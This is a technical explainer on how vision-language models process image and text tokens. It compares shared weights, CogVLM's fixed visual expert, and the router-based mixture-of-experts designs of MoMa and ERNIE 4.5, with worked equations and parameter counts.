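# Modality-Specific Weights in Vision-Language Models: Visual Experts and Mixture-of-Experts Routing

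## How a vision-language model processes image and text tokens

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. It can caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Most consist of a language model, a smaller network that turns images into vectors, and a connector between the two. The language model processes the image and text vectors in a single sequence.

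In the simplest designs, the language model applies the same weights (its learned numbers) to image and text vectors. CogVLM instead has a second set of weights for image vectors only. In several recent models, a small learned function picks a few sub-networks for each vector from a large pool, without receiving a label marking the vector as image or text. Image and text vectors can still end up in different sub-networks. Whether this is evidence of separate machinery for vision and language depends on what the sub-networks compute and on the standard machinery around them.

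### From an image to a token sequence

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) tests LLaVA 1.5, an open model with a widely copied design, on questions such as "What is on the bed?" To answer that question about a photograph of a bedroom, the system crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Inside the encoder, information flows between all patches in both directions, so the vector for a patch of pillow may already contain some information about the rest of the room.

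These vectors do not yet fit the language model, which works with vectors of a different width (a different count of numbers). The connector converts them. In the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single trained matrix $W$:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

where $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H$ the converted ones, which have the width of the language model's word vectors. Later models mostly use a small network of two or three layers instead. Each converted vector is an image token. The question takes a shorter route: a tokenizer splits it into words and word pieces, the text tokens, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model then joins the two lists into one sequence,

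$$[p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_T],$$

with image tokens $p$ and text tokens $e$. A place in this sequence is a position, and it is an image position or a text position according to what it holds. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, where patch vectors enter the language model's context just as the vector of any other token does.

The question about the bed is perhaps half a dozen text tokens, compared with 576 image tokens. The number of image tokens varies between models. Google's Gemma 4 caps each image at one of five limits, from 70 to 1,120 tokens (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one image token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). DeepSeek-VL2 cuts large images into tiles and compresses each tile's 729 vectors to 196 (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *DeepSeek-VL2*, 2024). Its formula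 also counts a thumbnail and some layout markers, so an image of one tile takes up 421 positions and a three-by-three grid of tiles takes up 2,017.

This can work with surprisingly little training. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then updated the language model as well. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined three language models to three vision encoders and trained only the connector. The resulting captions averaged 6.0 on a ten-point scale for accuracy and detail, compared with 8.5 for the finished model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. Weights trained only on text can therefore process image tokens usefully. The 2.5-point gap does not measure how much sharing weights reduces performance, because the finished model also had far more training of other kinds.

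Wu and colleagues compute the prediction error on text tokens only, and LLaVA's training likewise scores only the answer text. Image positions have no correct output of their own, so the model learns what to do at those positions only from how it affects the prediction of later text.

### Attention, feed-forward networks and the residual stream

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward network, or FFN, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it reads; both add to it. Write $h_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

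$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l, \qquad h_i^l = m_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l = \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$ that of the feed-forward network. Over all $L$ layers this gives

$$h_i^L = h_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a_i^l + f_i^l\right),$$

with $h_i^0$ the image or text token that entered at that position. (Real models also rescale a vector before each part reads it, which these equations leave out.)

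In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built a way of analysing transformers around this sum. They call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes back by addition, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The sum holds for any transformer of this design, but its usefulness for understanding models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues worked out their examples on models with at most two layers and no FFNs, and they describe their poor understanding of FFNs as a major weakness. This gap matters for mixture-of-experts designs because they change the FFN.

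Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, by comparing a projection of the vector at $i$ with a projection of the vector at $j$. The weights sum to one. The head then adds

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j^{l-1}$$

to the stream at $i$. The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head copies, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the copy down. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask: no position receives information from a later one. If the image precedes the question, then, the vectors at the image positions come out the same whatever the question asks, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. (Order matters here. Liu and colleagues put the image before or after the first question at random in training.)

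The feed-forward network (FFN) processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item, to produce a score for each item. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to give probabilities for the next token. The model uses these probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

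So attention has to move information about the bed from its image positions to the end of the sequence. Neo and colleagues blocked that route on 100 questions by stopping the final position from attending to the object's image tokens and those next to them. Doing this in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, but in layers 15 to 24 it cut performance to 82% of the original, and in all layers at once to 67%. The block left other paths open, such as through the words of the question, so the remaining performance doesn't show that the tokens are unimportant. When Neo and colleagues instead replaced those same tokens with an average vector, 87% of the answers that had been right became wrong, while replacing 40 random image tokens made none wrong. No single attention head seems essential to this transfer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*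 (2025) reports that removing a single head from LLaVA-1.5-7B made little difference on most samples.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the output layer to a vector from the middle of the model, which is possible because every vector in the stream has the width that layer expects. It computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^l)$ and lists the top-ranked vocabulary items. Sensible words can reasonably be expected at text positions because training pushes the stream towards the next token. That reason doesn't apply at image positions, so it is a little odd that the method works there at all.

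Decoding image-token vectors into words works in part. *Encoded but Unused* gives the example of a plate in a photograph, where the image tokens' early-layer vectors decode to nothing useful, but those from the middle layers on decode to "plate", "white" and "round". Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5 more systematically, on 170 images with a large object, and found that 23.7% of the object's positions decoded to the correct class name at the best layer for each image. That layer was on average about three quarters of the way up the model. In the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%.

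Low figures like these may be due more to the logit lens than to the vectors. Krojer and colleagues compared image-token vectors with the vectors that the language model produces, at various layers, for words in about three million captions. Across 15 models and all the layers they tested, a GPT-5 judge rated 68% of image tokens interpretable by this comparison and 24% by the logit lens. Its ratings agreed substantially with those of human raters. The logit lens also tends to return the word that would come next, so on a patch showing the printed word "couch", it can return "potato". Its failure to find a word at an image position is therefore weak evidence that nothing word-like is there. However, Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they could read affects the model's answers.

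### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a dense model, each layer has one FFN and every token uses all of it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces it with many FFNs, the experts, of which each token uses only a few. A router makes the choice. In the notation of Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, slightly adapted, the router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. It scores the experts for the vector $m_i$, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

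$$r_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r m_i).$$

The layer keeps the set $\mathcal{T}_i$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, rescales those probabilities so that they sum to one, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs with these weights:

$$f_i = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{T}_i} \alpha_{i,e}\, E_e(m_i) + \sum_{s} S_s(m_i), \qquad \alpha_{i,e} = \frac{r_{i,e}}{\sum_{e' \in \mathcal{T}_i} r_{i,e'}}.$$

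The second sum covers shared experts $S_s$, which some designs include and which process every token without any routing.

In a toy example with four experts, $k = 2$ and vectors of width two, an image token has the vector $(2, -1)$ and a text token has the vector $(1, 1)$. Each expert's score for a token is the dot product of that expert's row in the router with the token's vector.

| Expert | Router row | Image token: score | Probability | Weight | Text token: score | Probability | Weight |
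|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.08 | – |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | – | 3 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | – | 1 | 0.08 | – |

Suppose that for the image token expert 1 returns $(1, 0)$ and expert 2 returns $(0, 2)$. The routed output is $0.73 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.27 \cdot (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54)$, and the stream moves from $(2, -1)$ to $(2.73, -0.46)$. A shared expert would add its output to the routed output. The model does not run experts 3 and 4 for this token.

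Here, expert 2 processes both tokens, expert 1 only the image token, and expert 3 only the text token. The router selects experts using only each token's vector, with no separate label marking it as image or text. If image vectors tend to point in one direction and text vectors in another, their routes will tend to differ.

Real layers are larger. In the largest version of DeepSeek-VL2, each MoE layer has 72 routed experts and two shared ones. Each token uses both shared experts and six of the routed ones, which can be chosen in about 156 million ways. This version computes the routing probabilities with a sigmoid, which scores each expert independently, while the smaller versions use the softmax. The flagship Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Training such a model usually includes load balancing to keep a few experts from receiving most of the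 tokens while the rest are rarely used.

### Four claims behind shared computation

Interpretability researchers often speak of "the" residual stream and "the" FFN of a layer without distinguishing image positions from text positions. This combines four claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

*Every position carries a vector of the same width, built by addition.* This holds exactly in LLaVA, by construction. The vectors can still differ in other ways, and Neo and colleagues note that image tokens typically enter with a much larger norm (length) than text tokens. Some recent models also add more terms to the sum, so an account that lists only attention and FFN outputs will miss part of the stream. Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from several depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the stream. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that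 the 8B model does this in its first three layers. At image positions in those layers, the update is $h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l + v_i^l$, where $v_i^l$ comes straight from the encoder. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds related schemes in IBM's Granite models.

Each layer of a dense model applies the same attention matrices and the same FFN at every position. An MoE layer also uses the same router and pool of experts at every position, so the layer as a whole is still a single function of the vector it receives. But two tokens with no routed expert in common pass through different expert weights, apart from those of any shared experts.

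If a direction means the same thing at image and text positions, then a vector that makes later layers treat the content as "plate" when added at a text position should do the same at an image position. No architecture guarantees this, but shared weights encourage it because both kinds of position feed the same matrices. Image tokens could still occupy directions that text never uses, and a matrix could handle the two sets of directions differently. The finding that image tokens resemble the model's own vectors for related words supports the idea of shared meaning. However, Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input resemble text vectors from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, more than text vectors at the input, so meanings may match across the two kinds of position without matching layer by layer.

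*Positions exchange information only through attention.* This follows from the equations above, since the FFN and the router each process one vector at a time. It applies only to the language model, because the patches have already exchanged information inside the encoder. In some newer models, attention also includes linear attention. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the Qwen3.5 language model has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention of this type passes information along in a running summary and never forms the table of weights $A_{ij}$, so there is no single entry to set to zero.

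Methods developed for dense models rely on these claims, mostly without stating them. The logit lens requires an additive stream and directions that keep their meaning. If the directions change meaning, the words it returns at an image position are only the nearest vocabulary entries to a vector that encodes something else. Blocking attention isolates a path only if no other channel connects the two positions. Elhage and colleagues' virtual weights multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to find how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier one. In a dense model, one product is valid for every token because all tokens share the same functions. With 72 routed experts in each of two layers, there are 5,184 such products between them, and which ones apply depends on the routes the tokens took.

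## Designs that give image tokens their own weights

The most direct way to separate image processing from text processing is fixed assignment, in which a token's type alone determines which weights process it. *CogVLM* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example. It starts with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on text, and adds a second set of attention and FFN weights to each layer, called the visual expert, for image tokens only.

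The name "visual expert" can mislead readers who know mixture-of-experts models, because CogVLM has no router. It sends all image tokens, and only image tokens, through the visual expert. A count of which tokens use which weights would therefore show perfect separation even before training. This separation is part of the design, so it is not evidence that images and text need different computation.

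### Inside a CogVLM layer

The two projections that an attention head compares are the query and the key, and the one it copies is the value. CogVLM computes all three with weights that depend on the token's type. If the rows of $X_I$ are the image vectors entering a layer and the rows of $X_T$ the text vectors, then

$$Q = \mathrm{concat}(X_I W_I^Q,\; X_T W_T^Q),$$
$$K = \mathrm{concat}(X_I W_I^K,\; X_T W_T^K),$$
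$$V = \mathrm{concat}(X_I W_I^V,\; X_T W_T^V),$$

where the matrices marked $I$ belong to the visual expert, those marked $T$ are Vicuna's, and concat joins the rows into one sequence again. Attention then runs over the whole sequence,

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{mask}(QK^\top)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with $d$ the width of a head and the causal mask in place between image tokens too. The FFN follows the same pattern as the projections:

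$$\mathrm{FFN}(X) = \mathrm{concat}(\mathrm{FFN}_I(X_I),\; \mathrm{FFN}_T(X_T)).$$

Image and text tokens interact only in the attention step, where a query that Vicuna's weights computed at a text position can match a key that the visual expert computed at an image position.

The visual expert's matrices have the same shapes as Vicuna's and start as copies of them, so at the first training step CogVLM computes exactly what a model with shared weights would. Wang and colleagues copied the weights because they think each attention head in the language model already captures some aspect of meaning. The visual expert can then learn to transform image vectors to fit those heads.

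Pretraining used 1.5 billion image-text pairs and updated only the visual expert and the connector (called the adapter in the paper). Vicuna's own weights stayed frozen. As in LLaVA, only text tokens counted towards the loss.

Because the text weights are frozen, the model's output is identical to Vicuna's when the input contains no image. No position uses the visual expert or the adapter, so each layer applies Vicuna's weights to the same vectors it would receive in Vicuna. The vectors for text before an image also match Vicuna's, because the causal mask keeps that text from attending to the image. Text after an image passes through the same frozen weights, but its vectors change because it attends to image tokens.

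This guarantee holds for the pretrained base model but not for the first chat model, because Wang and colleagues updated the language weights during fine-tuning, at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other parameters. The conference version of the paper (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) instead describes applying the reduced rate to the vision encoder, and it is unclear whether the language weights were updated. Anyone relying on unchanged text behaviour in a CogVLM chat model would need to compare its text weights with Vicuna's first.

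Unusually, CogVLM also gives all image tokens the same position number. Vicuna represents word order by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its position number, so a match depends on the distance between two tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that image patches do not need separate numbers because the encoder has already put each patch's location into its vector. Ordinary numbering would also place the question hundreds or thousands of positions from the top of the image but much closer to the bottom, and they expected the model to attend too much to the bottom.

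At its higher resolution of 490 by 490 pixels, CogVLM divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 1,225 image tokens. In the code that the team released on Hugging Face, these tokens all share one position number, while the markers at the start and end of the image each have their own. The image therefore takes up 1,227 places in the sequence but advances the position number by only three. The attention mask still follows the tokens' actual order, so a patch in the top row cannot attend to one in the bottom row even though they share a position number.

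### The argument from mismatch

Wang and colleagues begin their case for the visual expert with shallow alignment, their term for training only a connector and leaving the language model frozen. Models built this way train quickly but perform worse than models with trainable language weights. In the 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker performance.

One reason to give image tokens their own weights is that image features do not match frozen text weights. The language model learned its weights on text, and image features have no perfect counterpart among word vectors. Even if a connector places them as well as possible at the input, every layer then transforms them, and by the deep layers they may no longer resemble anything those layers learned to process. The other reason is that training on captions also teaches a model traits such as their typical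 length and writing style. When the language model is frozen, only the image vectors can encode these traits, which weakens the link between the vectors and the picture's content.

The idea of giving image tokens their own weights came from comparing two ways of adapting a text model without retraining all of it. P-tuning learns a few extra vectors to put in front of the prompt, while LoRA makes small changes to the weights in every layer. LoRA gives better and more stable results, and Wang and colleagues suspect that image tokens in a frozen model have the same limits as p-tuning's extra vectors.

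Training the language model itself on images would also remove the mismatch, but it can damage the model's performance on text. When Wang and colleagues trained one on image-caption pairs from LAION, a dataset collected from the web, its score on MMLU fell to 24.9 after 2,500 steps. MMLU is a text-only exam with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25.

The forgetting has been measured, but the mismatch is a conjecture that Wang and colleagues infer from the performance of trained models. They did not measure how far image vectors drift from text vectors in the deep layers. Other findings support the conjecture only in part. Krojer and colleagues found that input image tokens resemble mid-layer text vectors, which agrees with the first step of the argument. But they also found that most image tokens were interpretable in their models, including ones with frozen language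 weights, which would be surprising if the mismatch were severe. In CogVLM, a visual expert that started as a copy of the text weights did better than one that started from random numbers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that text weights can already process image tokens to some extent.

Preventing forgetting would be enough to justify the design, because separate weights for image tokens protect the language model's original weights from image training. That protection works whether or not images need a different kind of computation from text, so the decision to build a visual expert is weak evidence that they do.

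### How many parameters the visual expert has

Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, vectors of width 4,096 and an FFN of width 11,008. Its FFN has three matrices, one more than the simplest version, because it uses a second projection of the input to scale the first. A full second copy of a layer's matrices adds the following parameters:

| Part | Parameters per layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × 4,096² = 50.3 million | 1.61 billion |
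| Attention output matrix | 4,096² = 16.8 million | 0.54 billion |
| FFN | 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135.3 million | 4.33 billion |
| Total | 202.4 million | 6.48 billion |

In their text, Wang and colleagues name only a "QKV matrix" (for queries, keys and values) and an FFN as parts of the visual expert, which together have 5.94 billion parameters. Yet they give the number of trainable parameters as 6.5 billion in one place and 6.6 billion in another. The attention output matrix, $W_O$, accounts for the difference. With it, the visual expert has 6.48 billion parameters, and the adapter's 140 million bring the total to 6.62 billion.

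In the released code, each attention layer has one output matrix for image tokens and another for text tokens, alongside the separate query, key and value weights. The CogVLM implementation in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, loads the same pairs of matrices. Both versions apply the same norms, the rescaling steps before attention and before the FFN, to all tokens. In the adapter's code, also on Hugging Face, three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 account for about 135 million of the 140 million parameters, and a smaller matrix that converts the encoder's width accounts for most of the rest.

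The code differs slightly from the equations. It sends a position to the visual expert only if that position and the next one both carry the image label. The last position with that label is the end-of-image marker, so Vicuna's text weights process it instead. Because the marker comes after all the patches and can attend to them, the text weights start processing information from the image before the first word of the question.

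About 169 million of the visual expert's 6.48 billion parameters, or 2.6%, cannot affect an answer. These are the last layer's FFN weights for image tokens and the query and output matrices that feed it. The model doesn't use the image positions again after that layer's attention step, so these parameters also receive no training signal from the loss.

The project's documentation, *CogVLM & CogAgent*, describes the system as having 10 billion visual parameters and 7 billion language parameters. The visual figure includes the vision encoder, which Wang and colleagues report as 4.4 billion. The encoder, adapter and visual expert add up to about 11 billion, so the published figure of 10 billion is loosely rounded. Only around 60% of the "visual" parameters are inside the language model.

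The visual expert increases the language model from about 6.7 to 13.2 billion parameters, but the computation per token stays the same. In each layer, a token passes through 202 million weights, either Vicuna's or an equally large set in the visual expert. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, this comes to roughly 13 billion operations per token over the 32 layers either way. The larger model does need more memory, about 26 gigabytes instead of 13 at two bytes per parameter. The visual expert isn't used while the model generates its answer, because the image's keys and values are already stored, but it normally stays in memory for the next image.

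### Relatives of CogVLM

Fixed assignment is older than CogVLM. VLMo and BEiT-3, two models from Microsoft researchers, gave image and text tokens separate FFNs but shared attention. When the input was an image-text pair, FFNs in the upper layers of both models processed image and text tokens together. Both models predate the current type of chat model and were used mainly for tasks such as matching images with captions and answering short questions.

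Mixture-of-Transformers goes furthest in the other direction. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, give each modality its own copy of everything except the token embeddings: norms, query, key and value matrices, attention output matrix and FFN. In their notation, where $m_i$ is the modality of token $i$,

$$Q_i = x_i W_Q^{m_i}, \qquad K_i = x_i W_K^{m_i}, \qquad V_i = x_i W_V^{m_i}.$$

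The layer groups the tokens by modality and applies each group's projections. It then restores the original order, runs attention over the full sequence, and splits the tokens again for the output matrix, norms and FFN. As in CogVLM, this takes the same number of operations as an ordinary dense model.

Liang and colleagues had a different purpose, since they trained their models from scratch and had no pretrained language model to preserve. Their models also learn to generate images, and in some versions speech, so image positions have their own training targets. In one setting, an image is 1,024 tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, and the model predicts them one by one as it predicts words.

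Liang and colleagues give two reasons for assigning weights by modality. Earlier work had suggested that a simple rule based on modality does better than a learned router, perhaps because the router and its experts are both poorly trained at the start and destabilise each other. They also examined a dense 7B model that used the same weights for text, images and speech, and found that its vectors formed separate clusters by modality in all four layers they plotted. They read the clusters as a sign that the model processes the modalities differently. The plots don't establish this, because a constant offset can separate two clusters even when a shared matrix applies the same operation to both.

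Other designs use separate weights to do without a vision encoder. The language model receives barely processed image patches and has to extract visual features itself. Mono-InternVL adds a second FFN for image tokens to a pretrained language model and leaves attention shared, much like CogVLM without the attention half of its visual expert. *EVEv2* (2025) describes a model with separate query, key and value matrices, norms and FFNs for image and text tokens. Its designers started from an earlier model with shared weights and measured how much each part changed during visual training. They concluded from the changes in the norms and FFNs that sharing these parts causes interference between images and text. For one stage of training, they updated only the new visual layers and the layer that converts patches into vectors.

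Giving image tokens their own norms adds few parameters, since a norm has only one learned number per vector coordinate. But sharing norms preserves text behaviour only if they stay frozen, as they do in CogVLM's pretraining, because changing a shared norm during image training would also change text-only outputs.

BAGEL resembles Mixture-of-Transformers but divides the tokens differently. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the model, describes two complete transformers, one for understanding and one for generation, that share attention over a single sequence. Each has its own visual encoder. *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025), which builds on BAGEL, specifies that the understanding half receives image tokens from a vision transformer, the usual type of encoder for image questions, while the generation half works with an autoencoder, a network that compresses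 and reconstructs images.

BAGEL splits its weights by task. When it answers a question about a photograph, the image tokens and the words of the question go through the same weights, as in LLaVA. It uses separate weights when it produces or edits an image. The two sets of weights are the same size. *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) lists 7.62 billion parameters for each, and *G$^2$TR* (2026) gives 14 billion in total with 7 billion active. Citing BAGEL as a model with image-specific weights is therefore ambiguous unless the citation specifies which image tokens are meant.

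*Towards Enhanced Image Generation Via Multi-modal Chain of Thought* (2025) describes MINT, a smaller model that combines both kinds of split. It has one expert for language, one for understanding images and one for generating them. Each expert has its own weights for everything except the embeddings, and all three take part in the same attention step. The language expert starts from Qwen2-0.5B, a text model with half a billion parameters.

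| Design | Basis of the split | Norms | Queries, keys, values | Attention output matrix | FFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMo, BEiT-3 | Modality | – | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| CogVLM | Modality | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Mixture-of-Transformers | Modality | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Mono-InternVL | Modality | – | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| EVEv2 | Modality | Separate | Separate | – | Separate |
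| MINT | Modality and task | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| BAGEL | Task | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

A dash marks a part that the design's list of separated components does not mention. Reading a dash as "shared" is risky because CogVLM's output matrix was also missing from such a list. Only the CogVLM row was checked against the code.

### Which recent models still use fixed assignment

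CogVLM's developers have partly abandoned the visual expert. In *CogVLM2*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept it for their main image model, which they built on LLaMA3-8B. That model's code on Hugging Face also adds a constant term to the queries, keys and values for images but not for text. They dropped the visual expert from a sibling model, GLM-4V-9B, to reduce deployment and computation costs. To preserve that model's language ability, they mixed ordinary text into the image training. This mostly worked, but there was a trade-off between image and language performance, and the model became slightly worse at language tasks.

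The video version, CogVLM2-Video, also seems to lack the visual expert. Its attention code on Hugging Face defines only language weights. Hong and colleagues list 19 billion parameters for CogVLM2 and 12 billion for CogVLM2-Video, although both use the same language model and vision encoder. The difference of 7 billion is almost exactly the size of a second copy of LLaMA3-8B's layers, which also suggests that the visual expert is missing.

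Most large models of 2025 and 2026 instead use the same pool of experts for image and text tokens. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering literature up to October 2026, describes this as a common pattern, in which a vision encoder feeds a language model with MoE layers. Its examples include DeepSeek-VL2, Kimi K2.5, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V, which comes from the company behind CogVLM. ERNIE 5.0 extends the approach to video and audio with a router that does not take modality into account. The survey does not describe any of the large models in this group as assigning tokens by type, but it notes that little public information exists on how experts relate to modality in two of them, Mistral Large 3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL.

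Models that generate images as well as read them still use fixed assignment. Examples include BAGEL, MINT and InternVL-U, which *G$^2$TR* describes as a 4-billion-parameter model that attaches a specialised image generator to an existing vision-language model and has modality-specific modules and separate visual encoders. These models have to produce both text and images. BAGEL, for example, learns to produce text by predicting the next token and images by turning noise into a picture step by step. This gives designers a reason to use separate weights that doesn't apply to models that only answer questions about images.

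## Designs in which a router picks the experts

CogVLM's assignment rule depends only on a token's type. A learned router can replace that rule entirely or work within it. To compare the options, write the score of expert $e$ for token $i$ as

$$s_{i,e} = w_e \cdot m_i + B_{e,t_i}.$$

Here $w_e$ is the expert's row in the router, $m_i$ is the token's vector and $t_i$ is its type, image or text. The term $B$ is zero if tokens of that type may use the expert and minus infinity otherwise. If each type has only one permitted expert, the layer uses fixed assignment, as CogVLM's FFNs do. If each type has several permitted experts, the type determines a group and the learned scores determine which experts in the group process the token, as in MoMa and ERNIE 4.5. If $B$ is zero everywhere, the routing is modality-agnostic, as in Aria, DeepSeek-VL2, Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4.

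A routing map shows how often image and text tokens use each expert. In MoMa and ERNIE 4.5, as in CogVLM, the separation between image and text experts is part of the design, and training determines only how often tokens use each expert within a group. In a modality-agnostic model, any separation results from training, which includes load balancing as well as learning to predict tokens.

### MoMa's two-step routing

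*MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) builds on Chameleon, a Meta model that reads and generates both text and images. Chameleon converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list of 8,192 visual codes. These codes are in the same vocabulary as the word pieces, so a token's vocabulary number determines whether it is text or image.

A MoMa layer applies the same attention weights to all tokens but divides its FFN experts into a text group and an image group, each with its own router. In the notation used so far, with $m$ text experts $E^T_e$ and $n$ image experts $E^I_e$, the layer computes

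$$f_i = \begin{cases} \sum_{e=1}^{m} g_{i,e}\, E^{T}_e(m_i) & \text{if token } i \text{ is text} \\ \sum_{e=1}^{n} g_{i,e}\, E^{I}_e(m_i) & \text{if token } i \text{ is an image token,} \end{cases}$$

$$g_{i,e} = \begin{cases} \sigma(w_e \cdot m_i) & \text{if expert } e \text{ selects token } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because the sigmoid $\sigma$ treats each score independently, the weights on a token's experts need not sum to one.

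The main version has four experts in each group. Lin and colleagues expected separate groups to help because image and text tokens differ in information density and redundancy. Routing within a group lets a token's content affect which weights process it. Lin and colleagues report that the design reached a given training loss with less computation than a dense model.

With one expert per group, MoMa reduces to fixed assignment in the FFN, much like Mono-InternVL. Lin and colleagues started some training runs from this reduced form. They trained one text FFN and one image FFN for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, copied each into several experts, and added random noise to the router scores to help the copies diverge. They delayed the router because the vectors are still poor early in training, and a router trained on them then learns to divide them badly. Liang and colleagues gave a similar reason for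 avoiding learned routers altogether.

When text and image experts are in separate groups, the designers must decide how much capacity each modality gets. Lin and colleagues tried splits of seven text experts to one image expert, six to two, and four to four. They chose four to four even though six to two had a slightly lower loss, because an even split was easier to balance with their mix of training data. MoMa trains efficiently only if the ratio of text to image tokens on each processor roughly matches the ratio of text to image experts. Otherwise, processors wait for whichever group has more work.

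### Expert-choice routing and causality

MoMa uses expert-choice routing, which reverses the usual selection: each expert processes the tokens that score highest for it. If a batch contains $b$ tokens of one type and that type's group has $n$ experts, each expert takes

$$k = \frac{b}{n}$$

of them. With 1,000 image tokens and four image experts, each expert processes 250. That makes 1,000 selections for 1,000 tokens, or one expert per token on average, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of the dense model. But one token may go through all four experts and another through none, in which case the experts contribute nothing to its vector.

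Having each expert pick a fixed number of tokens gives every expert in a group the same load without an extra training penalty. But it breaks causality, the rule that the computation at one position must not depend on later positions. Suppose an expert can process two of eight tokens, and the first three tokens score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two are selected so far, but if the fourth token scores 0.8, it displaces the second. The FFN output at position 2 then depends on the token at position 4, which doesn't exist yet when the model processes position 2 during generation. The selection also runs across the whole batch, so a token's route can depend on unrelated documents in the batch. The causal mask in attention doesn't prevent these dependences because they enter through the router.

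MoMa's repair has two parts. One is the sigmoid, which allows the model to compute a token's weight without seeing any other token. The other is a set of auxiliary routers that predict, from the token's vector alone, whether an expert would have selected it. For each group, the auxiliary router computes

$$g^{\mathrm{aux}}_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(m_i W_{a1})\, W_{a2}\big),$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, $W_{a1}$ halves the width of the vector, and $W_{a2}$ produces one number per expert. At a width of 2,048 with four experts per group, this takes about 2.1 million weights, compared with 8,192 for the main router.

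Lin and colleagues trained the auxiliary routers after the main model. For each token and expert, the training label was whether the expert had selected that token when choosing from the whole batch. At inference, an expert processes a token if the auxiliary router's output is above 0.5, and the main router supplies only the weight $\sigma(w_e \cdot m_i)$. With this rule, experts no longer process equal numbers of tokens.

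The repair worked for expert selection but not for mixture-of-depths, an addition to MoMa that lets tokens skip some layers. Lin and colleagues found that random errors in just over 0.5% of the skipping decisions removed the benefit in a 635-million-parameter model. They think expert selection tolerates errors better because other experts can still process a misrouted token, whereas nothing compensates for a wrongly skipped layer. If they are right, which expert in its group processes a token matters less than clear patterns in a routing map might suggest.

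### From ERNIE 4.5 to ERNIE 5.0

Baidu used separate groups of experts on a much larger scale in ERNIE 4.5. The documentation for the version with 424 billion parameters, *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*, lists 54 layers, 64 text experts, and 64 vision experts, with eight experts used for each token. Baidu calls the scheme modality-isolated routing and says it is meant to keep one modality from hindering the learning of the other.

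The first two training stages updated only the text-related parameters. A final stage added the vision encoder, the connector and the vision experts. As in CogVLM, the image weights were therefore added to a model that could already process language, whereas MoMa trained its two expert groups together from the start.

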